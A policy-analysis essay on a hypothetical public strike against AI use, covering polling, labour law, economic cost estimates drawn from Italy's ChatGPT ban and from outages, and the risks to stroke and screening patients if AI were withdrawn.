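It isn't clear how much of the opposition to data centres is about AI. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May essay, cites the commentator Matthew Yglesias's argument that the opposition has more to do with people not wanting large buildings near them. The Annenberg figures mostly fit that view. Opposition rose 12 points while the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change too small to mean much. Heavy AI users also opposed local data centres almost as often as people who never used AI (60% and 64%). But the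 drop from 57% to 38% in the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that some people object to unregulated AI as well as to the buildings.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in October, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November midterms. Graham Platner, a left-wing Senate candidate in Maine, had promised in May to support "anything" that slowed their construction. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

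Neither party had much of a lead on AI. According to Labow, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In toss-up House districts, AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found 81% of voters in favour of safety rules and 8% in favour of no regulation. These figures predate the November vote and don't show that AI decided any race. Voters can hold strong views on AI and still vote on prices, and Free Systems calculated from an April Fox News poll that no more than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue.

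Low priority may also explain why few laws have followed. Free Systems reviewed three years of state AI bills and found that those about work were modest, mostly limiting how employers use AI to monitor staff or make decisions about them. Democrats tended to propose restricting such uses, while Republicans tended to seek data and workforce planning. In May, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order directing the state to explore severance standards and ways for workers to own a share of companies, according to ZNetwork (2026). These are responses to job losses, and none would slow AI down or turn it off.

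### Unions and AI companies

British unions have mostly asked for a say over AI rather than its removal. The TUC, the country's main union federation, argues in *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026) that employers and ministers want faster adoption and need workers' cooperation to get it. It wants to trade that cooperation for higher pay, shorter hours and a legal right to shape high-impact AI at work. A month-long refusal could help such a federation bargain, but a permanent shutdown would remove the gains it hopes to share. American labour leaders are harder to predict, since some helped to found the group that called October's walkout to demand a freeze.

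AI companies have already offered concessions without facing a strike. Free Systems describes an OpenAI policy paper from April that suggested a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and a public wealth fund, and an earlier Anthropic paper that floated taxes on computing. The essay compares such plans to a settlement offer made before negotiations begin. According to the essay, the people affected might accept the offer and ask for more, or reject it as illegitimate, but are very unlikely to treat it as binding. In a strike, such plans would probably become the companies' opening position.

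AI companies have also changed how they talk about jobs. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A year later, he suggested that automating most of a job can expand the part that remains. ZNetwork, a left-wing site, attributes the change to bad polling. That is possible, but executives may also have changed their minds because AI still had little visible effect on overall unemployment when Free Systems examined the figures in May 2026.

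The AI industry is also spending money to influence politicians. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fundraising network backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A strike big enough to frighten politicians would probably attract much more money.

### Whether the protests are manufactured or overdue

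Some critics think organisers have created the alarm they claim to represent. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, describes a small but vocal group marching outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September to warn of human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to publicise AI risks "propaganda" and alleged that "unaccountable dark money" pays for them.

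Critics of the protests have some good evidence. Transformer reports that Stop the AI Race, a March protest in San Francisco, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. ZNetwork, which is far more sympathetic to the cause, also calls the opposition small and scattered. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Politicians would therefore be wrong to treat the marchers' main message as the public's main concern.

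The wider public unease about AI looks real. Pollsters with very different politics keep finding it. Fox News (2026), for example, surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May and found broad agreement that AI needs regulation. Unions and churches also use professional organisers and printed T-shirts for their protests, so these don't show that a protest is fake. To show that the movement was manufactured, critics would need evidence that hidden funders created the support rather than helped existing supporters to meet.

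Supporters of public protest argue that it should have started years ago, and that researchers worried about AI spent too long talking privately to executives and officials while ordinary people's anger went unorganised. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw crowds that protests about extinction don't. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that such a broad movement would drop the catastrophic risks and waste its experts' credibility. This problem would be severe for a nationwide strike, because a third of the country would have to agree on what to demand.

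Violence could quickly turn public opinion against a strike. In April, someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted in an online forum run by the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but many people on social media cheered it. Opponents of a strike would use an attack like this against all the strikers, including those who had only deleted an app.

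### What a government could do about a strike

Governments have long-standing ways to deal with striking workers. Most of these methods rely on a duty to work or on a service that the strikers provide to other people, and a user strike involves neither.

| Response | Against a labour strike | Against a user strike |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | Mediate, or settle directly with public employees | Possible if somebody can speak for the strikers |
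| Ignore it | Often works once strikers run short of pay | Less reliable, since most strikers lose no wages |
| Order strikers back | Possible for some public employees and in emergencies | There is no job to go back to |
| Require a minimum service | Some staff keep hospitals, power or trains running | Strikers provide no service to others by using AI |
| Seek an injunction | A court can halt an unlawful strike | A court would need an unlawful act, such as blocking an entrance |

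American courts would very likely protect a peaceful user strike. In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants to demand racial equality, and the merchants sued for their losses. The Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. People who refused to use AI until the government acted would have a similar claim.

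A government could still apply indirect pressure. Arkansas makes many companies that want state contracts either promise not to boycott Israel or accept a lower price, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022. A state might similarly try to favour contractors that use AI. It could also move a public service onto an AI system and close the human alternative, so that strikers would have to break the strike or go without the service.

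### Employees who refuse to use AI

An employer can generally decide which tools its staff use, so a striker may have a duty to use AI at work. Most American employees can lose their jobs for refusing a lawful instruction, unless a contract protects them or they have a claim based on something like disability or religion. But the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over working conditions, even without a union. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled that a Baltimore employer couldn't fire seven workers for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

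American law gives more protection to workers who stop all their work than to those who refuse only part of it. Suppose ten insurance clerks object to a compulsory AI tool. If they stay at their desks, process claims by hand and collect their pay, the labour board would probably call it a partial strike, which the National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect, and the employer could discipline them. If they walk out together over the tool, the Act generally does protect them, but they would lose their pay, and the employer could hire permanent replacements and take the strikers back only as jobs came open.

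If workers have a union, their employer may have to bargain before introducing a tool that changes working conditions. An employer that breaks this duty can't permanently replace workers who strike over the breach. But many union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force. The best protection is probably a clause written in advance, like the one screenwriters won in 2023 that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

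The Act is poorly suited to a strike with a political demand. The labour board's chief lawyer advised in 2008 that employers could apply their normal attendance rules to people who left work for political advocacy. Clerks would therefore have more legal protection if they walked out over their own employer's tool than if they walked out to make Congress switch AI off. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, independent contractors or public employees. Federal employees can't legally strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers in 1981 for ignoring an order to return to work.

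The strongest emergency power over strikes by private workers is in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets the president ask a federal court to halt a strike for up to 80 days if it affects a large part of an industry and threatens national health or safety. No president has used this power against data centre technicians, but the case for doing so becomes easier to make as hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI.

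German workers have more say before their employer introduces an AI tool. Staff in all but the smallest private workplaces can elect a works council, and employers need its agreement to introduce technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, which covers many AI tools. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This protection has gaps. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT, because they used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did with them.

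Works councils can't call strikes, however. Unions can, but German courts generally allow them to strike only for things that a collective agreement can settle, so a strike to make the government shut AI down would probably be unlawful. A strike for an agreement limiting AI at one company would be safer for workers in Germany than in the United States, because German employers can't permanently replace lawful strikers.

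### A day, a month and no end date

The running example is set in a country with politics and laws like those of the United States, where 33 of every 100 adults, all of them chatbot users, stop using AI.

A one-day strike would mostly lead to public statements. Sympathetic politicians would praise the strikers, opponents would call the strike manufactured, and companies would dispute how many people took part. There is good precedent for this in 2026, and for governments doing nothing more, since Congress did not impose a freeze after October's walkout. But nobody has seen how politicians behave when a third of adults join a protest, and they might be much more frightened than their response to the small marches suggests. Employers would probably leave most one-day refusals unpunished, though this is a guess.

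After a month, the government would need to offer something, most likely a commission. Weinberg, in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, recalls that fear of automation in the early 1960s led to a US presidential commission, and that the fear faded when unemployment fell. Companies would put forward their proposals for shorter working weeks and public funds. The polling suggests that safety rules for new models would satisfy much of the public, but whether they would satisfy people who had already gone a month without AI is conjecture. By then, some employers would have started disciplining staff, and the strike could turn into ordinary labour disputes.

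An open-ended strike has no real precedent. Only 16 of the 100 adults would still be using chatbots, so fewer people would defend them than a government might expect. Another 51 never used one, but many of them rely on banks, hospitals and shops that use AI. They might sympathise with the strikers for months, then turn against them if the strikers began to demand a general shutdown of AI.

The public's response would depend heavily on the economy. Free Systems predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, though it calls the threshold arbitrary. A strike that began under those conditions might grow instead of fading. Weinberg cites estimates that a wave of liberal protest in a congressional district cuts the Republican candidate's vote share by 6%, and that a wave of conservative protest raises it by the same amount. An AI strike that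 drew equally from both parties might not shift votes as predictably, and could hurt whichever party was in office.

Force is the least likely response as long as strikers only refuse to use AI. When English textile workers broke machines in the early 1800s, the government sent about 12,000 troops and executed more than a dozen people. A modern government might well send police to protect data centres from sabotage, but it would have no such reason to send them after people who simply stopped using AI.

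## What withdrawal would cost the economy

When an insurance office loses its AI tools, its staff take longer over every claim, and this loss recurs every day until the tools come back. A sudden stop also causes disruption, because software that relies on a model may fail and staff may not know how to finish work an AI agent had started. If AI stays off for years, the office also misses out on the better tools it would have had by then.

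Disruption is worst in the first days and shrinks as people adapt, while the lasting loss starts near zero and grows. An announced strike should cause less disruption than an unannounced shutdown of the same length, since firms can finish urgent work and arrange a fallback beforehand.

### An estimate for the United States

A rough estimate of the daily benefit needs only three numbers:

Cost per day = labour income per day × share of work hours that AI saves × share of that saving that no fallback recovers

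Labour income is a proxy for the value of the work, since an employer who pays $40 for an hour of labour presumably expects it to be worth at least $40.

US employers paid wages and benefits at an annual rate of $16.35 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to ALFRED's *National Income* (2026). Over 250 working days, that is about $65 billion a day.

The best source on time saved is a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which asks people who used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their job in the previous week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the saving at 2.17% of all work hours in the second quarter, up from 1.41% in late 2024. Both figures include the hours of people who don't use AI. In the same survey, 39.2% of workers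 had used AI for work in the past week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, so the average user saved about 5.5% of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

Multiplying $65 billion by 2.17% gives a loss of $1.4 billion per working day if fallbacks recover none of the saving. The table also shows the loss if fallbacks recover half the saving, and if only two-thirds of users stop, as in the example where 33 of every 49 chatbot users strike.

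| Who stops | Share of saving recovered | One working day | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | None | $1.4 billion | $29.5 billion |
| All users | Half | $0.7 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Two-thirds of users | None | $0.95 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Two-thirds of users | Half | $0.5 billion | $9.9 billion |

Labour income was 49.6% of all US income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The largest figures in the table therefore equal about 1.1% of national income over the same period. That would be a noticeable loss, roughly half a year of ordinary growth, but far from a collapse.

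The rows for two-thirds of users assume that strikers save as much time with AI as the users who carry on, which may be badly wrong. In the example, 24 of every 100 adults use chatbots daily. If those 24 account for all the time saved, a month's strike could cost from $10 billion, if only eight of them joined, to $29.5 billion, if all of them did, before any recovery. Managers would also have a large effect for their number, since AI saved them 3.5% of their hours in early 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* series for management occupations.

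OpenAI's figures would give a higher total. Companies that use AI at scale save 40 to 60 minutes per employee per day, according to a 2025 OpenAI report described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds*. If every American who uses AI at work each week saved that much time, withdrawing AI would cost $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion per working day. But OpenAI sells these tools, and companies that already use them at scale probably gain the most from them.

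### Why the cost could be higher

The survey probably misses much of what AI agents do. Its highest option is "more than 4 additional hours", so an engineer whose agents did 60 hours of programming last week would choose the same answer as one who saved five. The question also only covers work that somebody would otherwise have done. If an agent checks every invoice overnight and no employee has ever done so, the person in charge may report no saving, although the firm would lose the checks without AI.

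Estimates based on time savings also leave out failures that spread between firms. If a payroll company's AI support desk stops answering, its clients can't correct a wrong payment, and their staff may spend hours chasing the money even if they don't use AI themselves. Businesses usually cope with a failed supplier by finding another, but in a national shutdown the other suppliers might have lost the same tools.

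The formula counts only labour, but when clerks work more slowly, their company's offices and computers also produce less. If the income from such capital fell in the same proportion as labour income, the cost would double to nearly $3 billion per working day, or about $60 billion a month.

Investment is harder to include in the cost. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and investment was among the main contributors, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from BEA, the government's economic statistics agency. BEA doesn't say how much of that investment was for AI, but data centres were probably a large part. A strike that convinced investors that the public wouldn't tolerate AI could therefore slow the economy even if office workers barely noticed the missing tools.

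Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years, so a $500 billion fall in AI companies' market value would not mean that the country had produced $500 billion less that month. But the fall could still reduce output, because households that feel poorer tend to spend less and a company that can't raise money may stop building.

### Why the cost could be lower

Much of the work left undone during a short strike is only delayed. If the insurance clerks finish Tuesday's claims on Wednesday, customers wait a day longer and the office may pay some overtime. For a one-day strike, the share of the saving from AI that is lost for good could easily be below half. That share should rise as the strike goes on, because the backlog from a one-day strike may take a day to clear, while the backlog from a month-long strike may take weeks.

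Most workplaces also still have people who do the same job without AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations at least one in five workers used generative AI, but in most of these occupations fewer than half did. If AI were withdrawn, the non-users could at least teach colleagues who have forgotten how to do a task by hand.

Some of the time AI saves doesn't lead to more output. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* points out that people may spend part of it on leisure at work. If so, they would notice losing that leisure if AI were withdrawn, but their employer would lose less than the survey implies.

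Even when AI saves a lot of time on one step of a job, it can save little on the whole job. In an experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an AI assistant cut the time staff took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. The dissatisfaction rate fell from about 35% to 34%, but customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the assistant didn't seem to help staff solve more problems. Withdrawing it would have made Alibaba's chats slightly longer and changed little else.

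Economists have disagreed about how much of the saving appears in national statistics. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (February 2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI was saving 1.4% of work hours and had raised the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%. The economist Alex Imas at first saw no sign of such gains in the national figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he explains that a large upward revision had changed his mind by March 2026, though he doesn't treat the matter as settled.

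The loss would also be smaller if people could fall back on an older model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares the same programmers with and without access to a model that scored higher on standard tests. Access to the better model didn't increase the number of merged pull requests, which are finished pieces of code that a project has accepted. This count ignores how difficult or valuable each piece of code was, so the better model may have helped in other ways. But the result suggests that withdrawing only the newest models, as Anthropic did in June 2026, would cost much less than withdrawing all of them.

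### Programmers during Italy's ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT was breaking privacy law. OpenAI cut off users in Italy from 31 March until 28 April. Because the ban came without warning and applied to one country, economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere who kept their access. No other ban has given economists such a clean test of what happens when a whole country loses a chatbot. The results are dated, though, because ChatGPT was only four months old and couldn't do the long, independent tasks that agents do today.

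Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by following more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days after the ban with four working days before it, and Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT.

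That may be because ChatGPT in 2023 often produced faulty code, which beginners struggled to find and fix. The researchers also suggest ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Either way, a beginner using a coding agent in 2026 is in a very different position.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a loss over a longer period. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italian programmers' output, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed additions, fell by 6.4% during the ban and then recovered. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found for the first few days.

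Both results could be right if people spent the first days on work that was nearly finished and missed ChatGPT when they started something new. The studies also used different measures and comparison countries. Bonabi and colleagues' longer study period is more relevant to a month-long strike, but their estimate looks high because it is an average over all Italian programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers had been using it, those users would have had to lose about 19% of their output.

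The choice of measure can change the result completely. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which they later replaced, reported that programmers who belonged to an organisation were 50% less likely to release finished software on the first two working days after the ban. That figure is a poor measure of what a ban would cost, because it describes a two-day drop in a rare event and the same paper found that programmers recovered quickly.

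Both studies measured the effects of a ban that covered only one product and that people could get around. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the ban, though many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. A shutdown that also covered the alternatives would presumably have cost more.

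### Firms during Italy's ban

Investors expected Italy's ban on ChatGPT to hurt some companies more than others. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated each company's exposure, meaning how much of its work ChatGPT could do or help with, and matched Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks of the ban, the share prices of highly exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones. Small and new companies suffered most, perhaps because ChatGPT had given them cheap access to help that larger rivals could already afford.

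The 9% figure is a difference between two groups of companies, so it doesn't measure what the ban cost Italian business as a whole. The researchers found no significant change in the Italian stock market overall, and some investors may have moved money from exposed companies to their competitors. The exposed companies' shares didn't recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been reacting to the risk of further bans as well as to the month without ChatGPT. If so, even a short AI strike could reduce investment for much longer than it lasts.

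The ban also had effects that a count of hours saved would miss. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts in Italy published fewer profit forecasts than analysts abroad who covered the same companies, and that their forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, which makes trading more expensive.

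### What outages show

ChatGPT sometimes fails for a few hours, usually for reasons unrelated to what its users are doing that day, so economists can treat an outage as a small experiment. Most studies of these outages look at financial markets, because exchanges record trading minute by minute.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, concluded that a significant number of investors were using ChatGPT to make decisions. During eight major outages between February and August 2023, trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below its average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) divided the trading day into five-minute periods and found that individual investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages. The result held on days without company news or major economic announcements,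 which might also have affected trading.

The 6% fall in trading is mainly useful as evidence that some users stopped until ChatGPT came back, even though they could have switched to another chatbot or done the analysis themselves. It doesn't mean that economic output fell by 6%. An investor who waits two hours to buy a share has usually lost very little, and may have avoided a bad decision.

Losing AI could be expensive for a few users. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that didn't. The researchers used outages to check that AI was causing the difference. But one fund's trading gain often comes from another's loss. If every fund stopped using AI at once, most of the advantage would disappear, but investors as a group wouldn't be much poorer.

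Outages are a good test of the first hours of a strike, when disruption is greatest, but they provide little evidence about a month without AI. People expect ChatGPT to return the same day, so they postpone work instead of reorganising it.

### What users would accept to give AI up

Measuring the time AI saves at work leaves out most of what it does at home, where people use it to plan a holiday or understand a letter from their doctor. Their spending doesn't measure its value to them either, because many people pay nothing for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured that value by asking people how much money they would need in return for going without AI.

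In March 2026, researchers offered each of 1,908 American AI users one amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning. By comparing how many people accepted each amount, they estimated an average value of $124.50 a month. The median was only about $11, so half of users would accept that much or less. The average is much higher because a minority value AI very highly, and 12% refused even $500.

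Multiplying the average value per user by 115 million users aged 18 to 64 gives $172 billion a year, or about $14 billion a month. A July 2026 update by Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the total to $183 billion because the number of users had grown since March, although the average had fallen slightly.

The gap between the average and the median means that a strike could include most users and cost them little, if those who joined were the ones who value AI least. Applying the shape of the study's demand curve to these figures suggests that the two-thirds of users who value AI least get only about a twentieth of the total value, or roughly $700 million a month. Such a strike would put less pressure on AI companies than its size suggested, because their most committed customers would remain.

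No money changed hands, so people may have named amounts they wouldn't have accepted. They were also considering giving up AI alone, and the experiments with parents suggest they might accept less if everyone stopped together. On the other hand, the researchers capped the value at $500, and people may not have thought of the AI inside search engines and customer service.

Adding the $14 billion to the $29.5 billion in lost work time would count some losses twice, because almost half the people surveyed used AI for work and valued it partly for that reason. By either estimate, a month without chatbots would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars at most, as long as the disruption stayed small.

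### What transfers from internet shutdowns

Governments shut down the internet often enough that researchers have developed several ways to estimate the cost. A method from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, multiplies a country's output by the length of the shutdown and by the share of the economy that depends on the internet. A later African framework from CIPESA, a digital policy organisation, also includes losses that continue after the connection returns. The monitoring group NetBlocks (2018) built both approaches into a public calculator called COST. Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026) uses COST to estimate the worldwide total for the year.

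The NetLoss calculator from the Internet Society (2025), a non-profit organisation, uses statistics to estimate the economic effect of internet shutdowns. Governments often shut down the internet during unrest, and unrest itself harms the economy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would include damage that the unrest caused. NetLoss first predicts shutdowns from factors such as elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how output changes with the predicted length of a shutdown, after allowing for differences between countries.

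The methods can produce very different estimates. In the Internet Society's worked example, a ten-day shutdown in India in 2021 costs $83 million. By the example's measure of output, India produced about $279 billion in an average ten days that year, so the loss is 0.03% of output. If 5% of that output had depended on the internet, a simple proportional method would have put the loss at $14 billion, about 170 times as much.

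Part of the difference comes from how each method handles recovery. A proportional method counts all internet-dependent output as lost unless someone adjusts the estimate, while a statistical method counts only the output still missing from the country's annual figures. The NetLoss formula also multiplies the result by the share of that year's shutdowns of the same type, 35% in this example. That is hard to justify for a single event, since ten days offline shouldn't cost India less just because the government blocked social media more often that year.

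The estimate for an AI strike uses the proportional approach, but it starts with the hours AI saves instead of the whole output of firms that use AI. This fits much better because an office without AI usually keeps working more slowly, whereas a shop that takes orders online may sell nothing when the internet goes down. Counting all the output of AI-using firms as lost would wrongly assume that they produce nothing without AI.

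The statistical approach can't be used yet, because it needs many shutdowns in many countries, and Italy's single ban isn't enough. Studying what happens after service returns, as CIPESA does, would be worth doing now. A strike's organisers could ask firms how long they took to clear their backlog, which would show more about the cost than counting the hours they lost during the strike.

### Older AI in payments, fraud detection and logistics

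These estimates all concern generative AI, mostly the large language models behind chatbots. Banks and delivery companies were using other kinds of AI long before ChatGPT. A fraud detection system is trained on past card payments and gives each new payment a risk score in a fraction of a second. Logistics software predicts how much of each product a shop will need and chooses routes for the lorries that deliver it.

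These systems do work that no employee could do at the required speed, so saving staff time isn't their main benefit. Suppose a bank handles one million card payments a day, and without its fraud model it can't tell whether 20,000 of them are safe. If staff took five minutes to check each one, the bank would need more than 200 people working full days, and the checks would still be too slow for customers waiting in a shop. If the bank rejected all 20,000 and each was for $50, it would block $1 million of purchases a day. If it accepted them all, criminals would soon notice and attempt more fraud.

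Switching off these systems would cause failed payments, fraud and empty shelves. The losses could grow suddenly once a backlog filled a warehouse or criminals learned that nobody was checking. A bank could fall back on simple rules, such as blocking large purchases abroad, and many probably keep such rules ready. But these rules would miss some fraud that a model would catch, and would block more purchases by honest customers.

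A user strike would leave these systems running, but if strikers demanded that the government switch off "AI", an order with a broad definition could stop them. An order limited to chatbots and agents might cost about 1% of national income, plus disruption. If the order also stopped fraud screening without time to prepare, the estimate based on hours saved would be nearly useless, and the losses would also fall on people who had never used a chatbot.

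### If AI stays off

A permanent stop would give up future savings as well as present ones. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of work hours that AI saved rose by about half a percentage point a year. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 4.7% after five years, worth about $770 billion a year at today's pay. This estimate could be far too low if agents take over whole jobs, or too high if the people who could benefit from AI are already using it. It also leaves out discoveries that nobody would make without AI, which may be the largest loss and are almost impossible to price.

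The loss would shrink as employers adapted. At present levels of use, an employer could replace the time AI saves by hiring about two more people for every hundred employees. The country would lose less than the formula implies if those people had been unemployed, but if they left other jobs, their old work would go undone. Workers whose skills AI had made cheaper might earn more, and many strikers would see that higher pay as the purpose of the strike, even if the country as a whole became poorer.

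## What withdrawal would cost patients, disabled people and other users

The damage to patients and disabled people would depend mostly on how quickly the harm arrived and whether anyone else could do what the AI had been doing. Lost economic output is a poor guide to who would be hurt, because national income hardly changes if a stroke patient reaches surgery an hour late or a blind person can't read a letter about their benefits.

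What patients would lose also depends on who stops using AI. Patients who joined a strike could still go to a hospital that reads scans with AI, but a radiologist who joined would have to read scans without it. A shutdown could take it away from every hospital at once.

### Hospital care

Speed matters most in stroke care. Doctors can sometimes pull a clot out of a large artery in the brain through a thin tube, an operation called thrombectomy. First they have to find the clot and get the patient to a specialist centre. AI software can flag a likely clot on a brain scan within minutes. Every stroke centre in England has had such software since summer 2024, according to NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025).

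*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, compared 26 hospitals that adopted AI imaging support with England's other stroke hospitals between 2019 and 2023. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at the 26 hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% elsewhere. NHS England says that hospitals without a specialist centre transferred patients 64 minutes sooner when they used AI, and that each 20-minute delay cuts the chance of a full recovery by about 1%.

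If the 26 hospitals had only kept pace with the others, their rate would have reached 3.3% to 3.7%, so AI may account for about one extra thrombectomy per 100 stroke patients. England has around 80,000 strokes a year, which implies 60 to 90 missed thrombectomies for each month without AI. This estimate may be too high, because the first hospitals to adopt AI could have been improving for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial at four specialist centres in which treatment began only about 11 minutes sooner with AI alerts.

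Breast screening can wait longer, but without AI it needs more staff. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women that compared AI-supported reading of breast scans with the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Returning to two readers would therefore mean almost 80% more reading for the same number of women. A clinic could postpone a month of screening without much harm, but if it had already cut its staff, the queue would keep growing.

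Most doctors would lose less than this. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% used AI to summarise research and 28% to write up notes and billing codes, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Software that drafts notes from a recorded appointment saves about 16 minutes of paperwork a day, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. Losing it would inconvenience doctors but harm few patients.

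### Whether doctors lose skills to AI

If doctors have lost skills while using AI, withdrawing it could leave patients worse off than before hospitals adopted it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study in Poland of 19 experienced doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

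At the end of 2021, four clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on and off automatically, depending on the day. Researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be much smaller than six points.

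Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But their study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the mix of patients and the doctors' workload may also have changed. The biggest falls in detection came at the two clinics that had found the most adenomas beforehand, which could happen if those clinics had just had an unusually good three months.

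The results from days with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the original 28.4%, even though AI normally helps them find more growths. Something other than lost skill may therefore have pushed both rates down, though this smaller difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

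A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI completely (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
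|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss, if real, may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. A temporary loss would make a sudden withdrawal less harmful. But three of the six experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer growths afterwards and three found more, and a trial this small could easily miss a modest loss.

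If AI caused the whole fall in adenoma detection in Poland and then disappeared overnight, about 60 in every 1,000 patients would go home with an adenoma that the same doctors would once have found. Most adenomas take years to become cancer, so a few weeks of missed adenomas would do limited damage, especially if clinics called those patients back. Stroke teams don't have that much time, and no study has been found of how well they read scans after losing AI.

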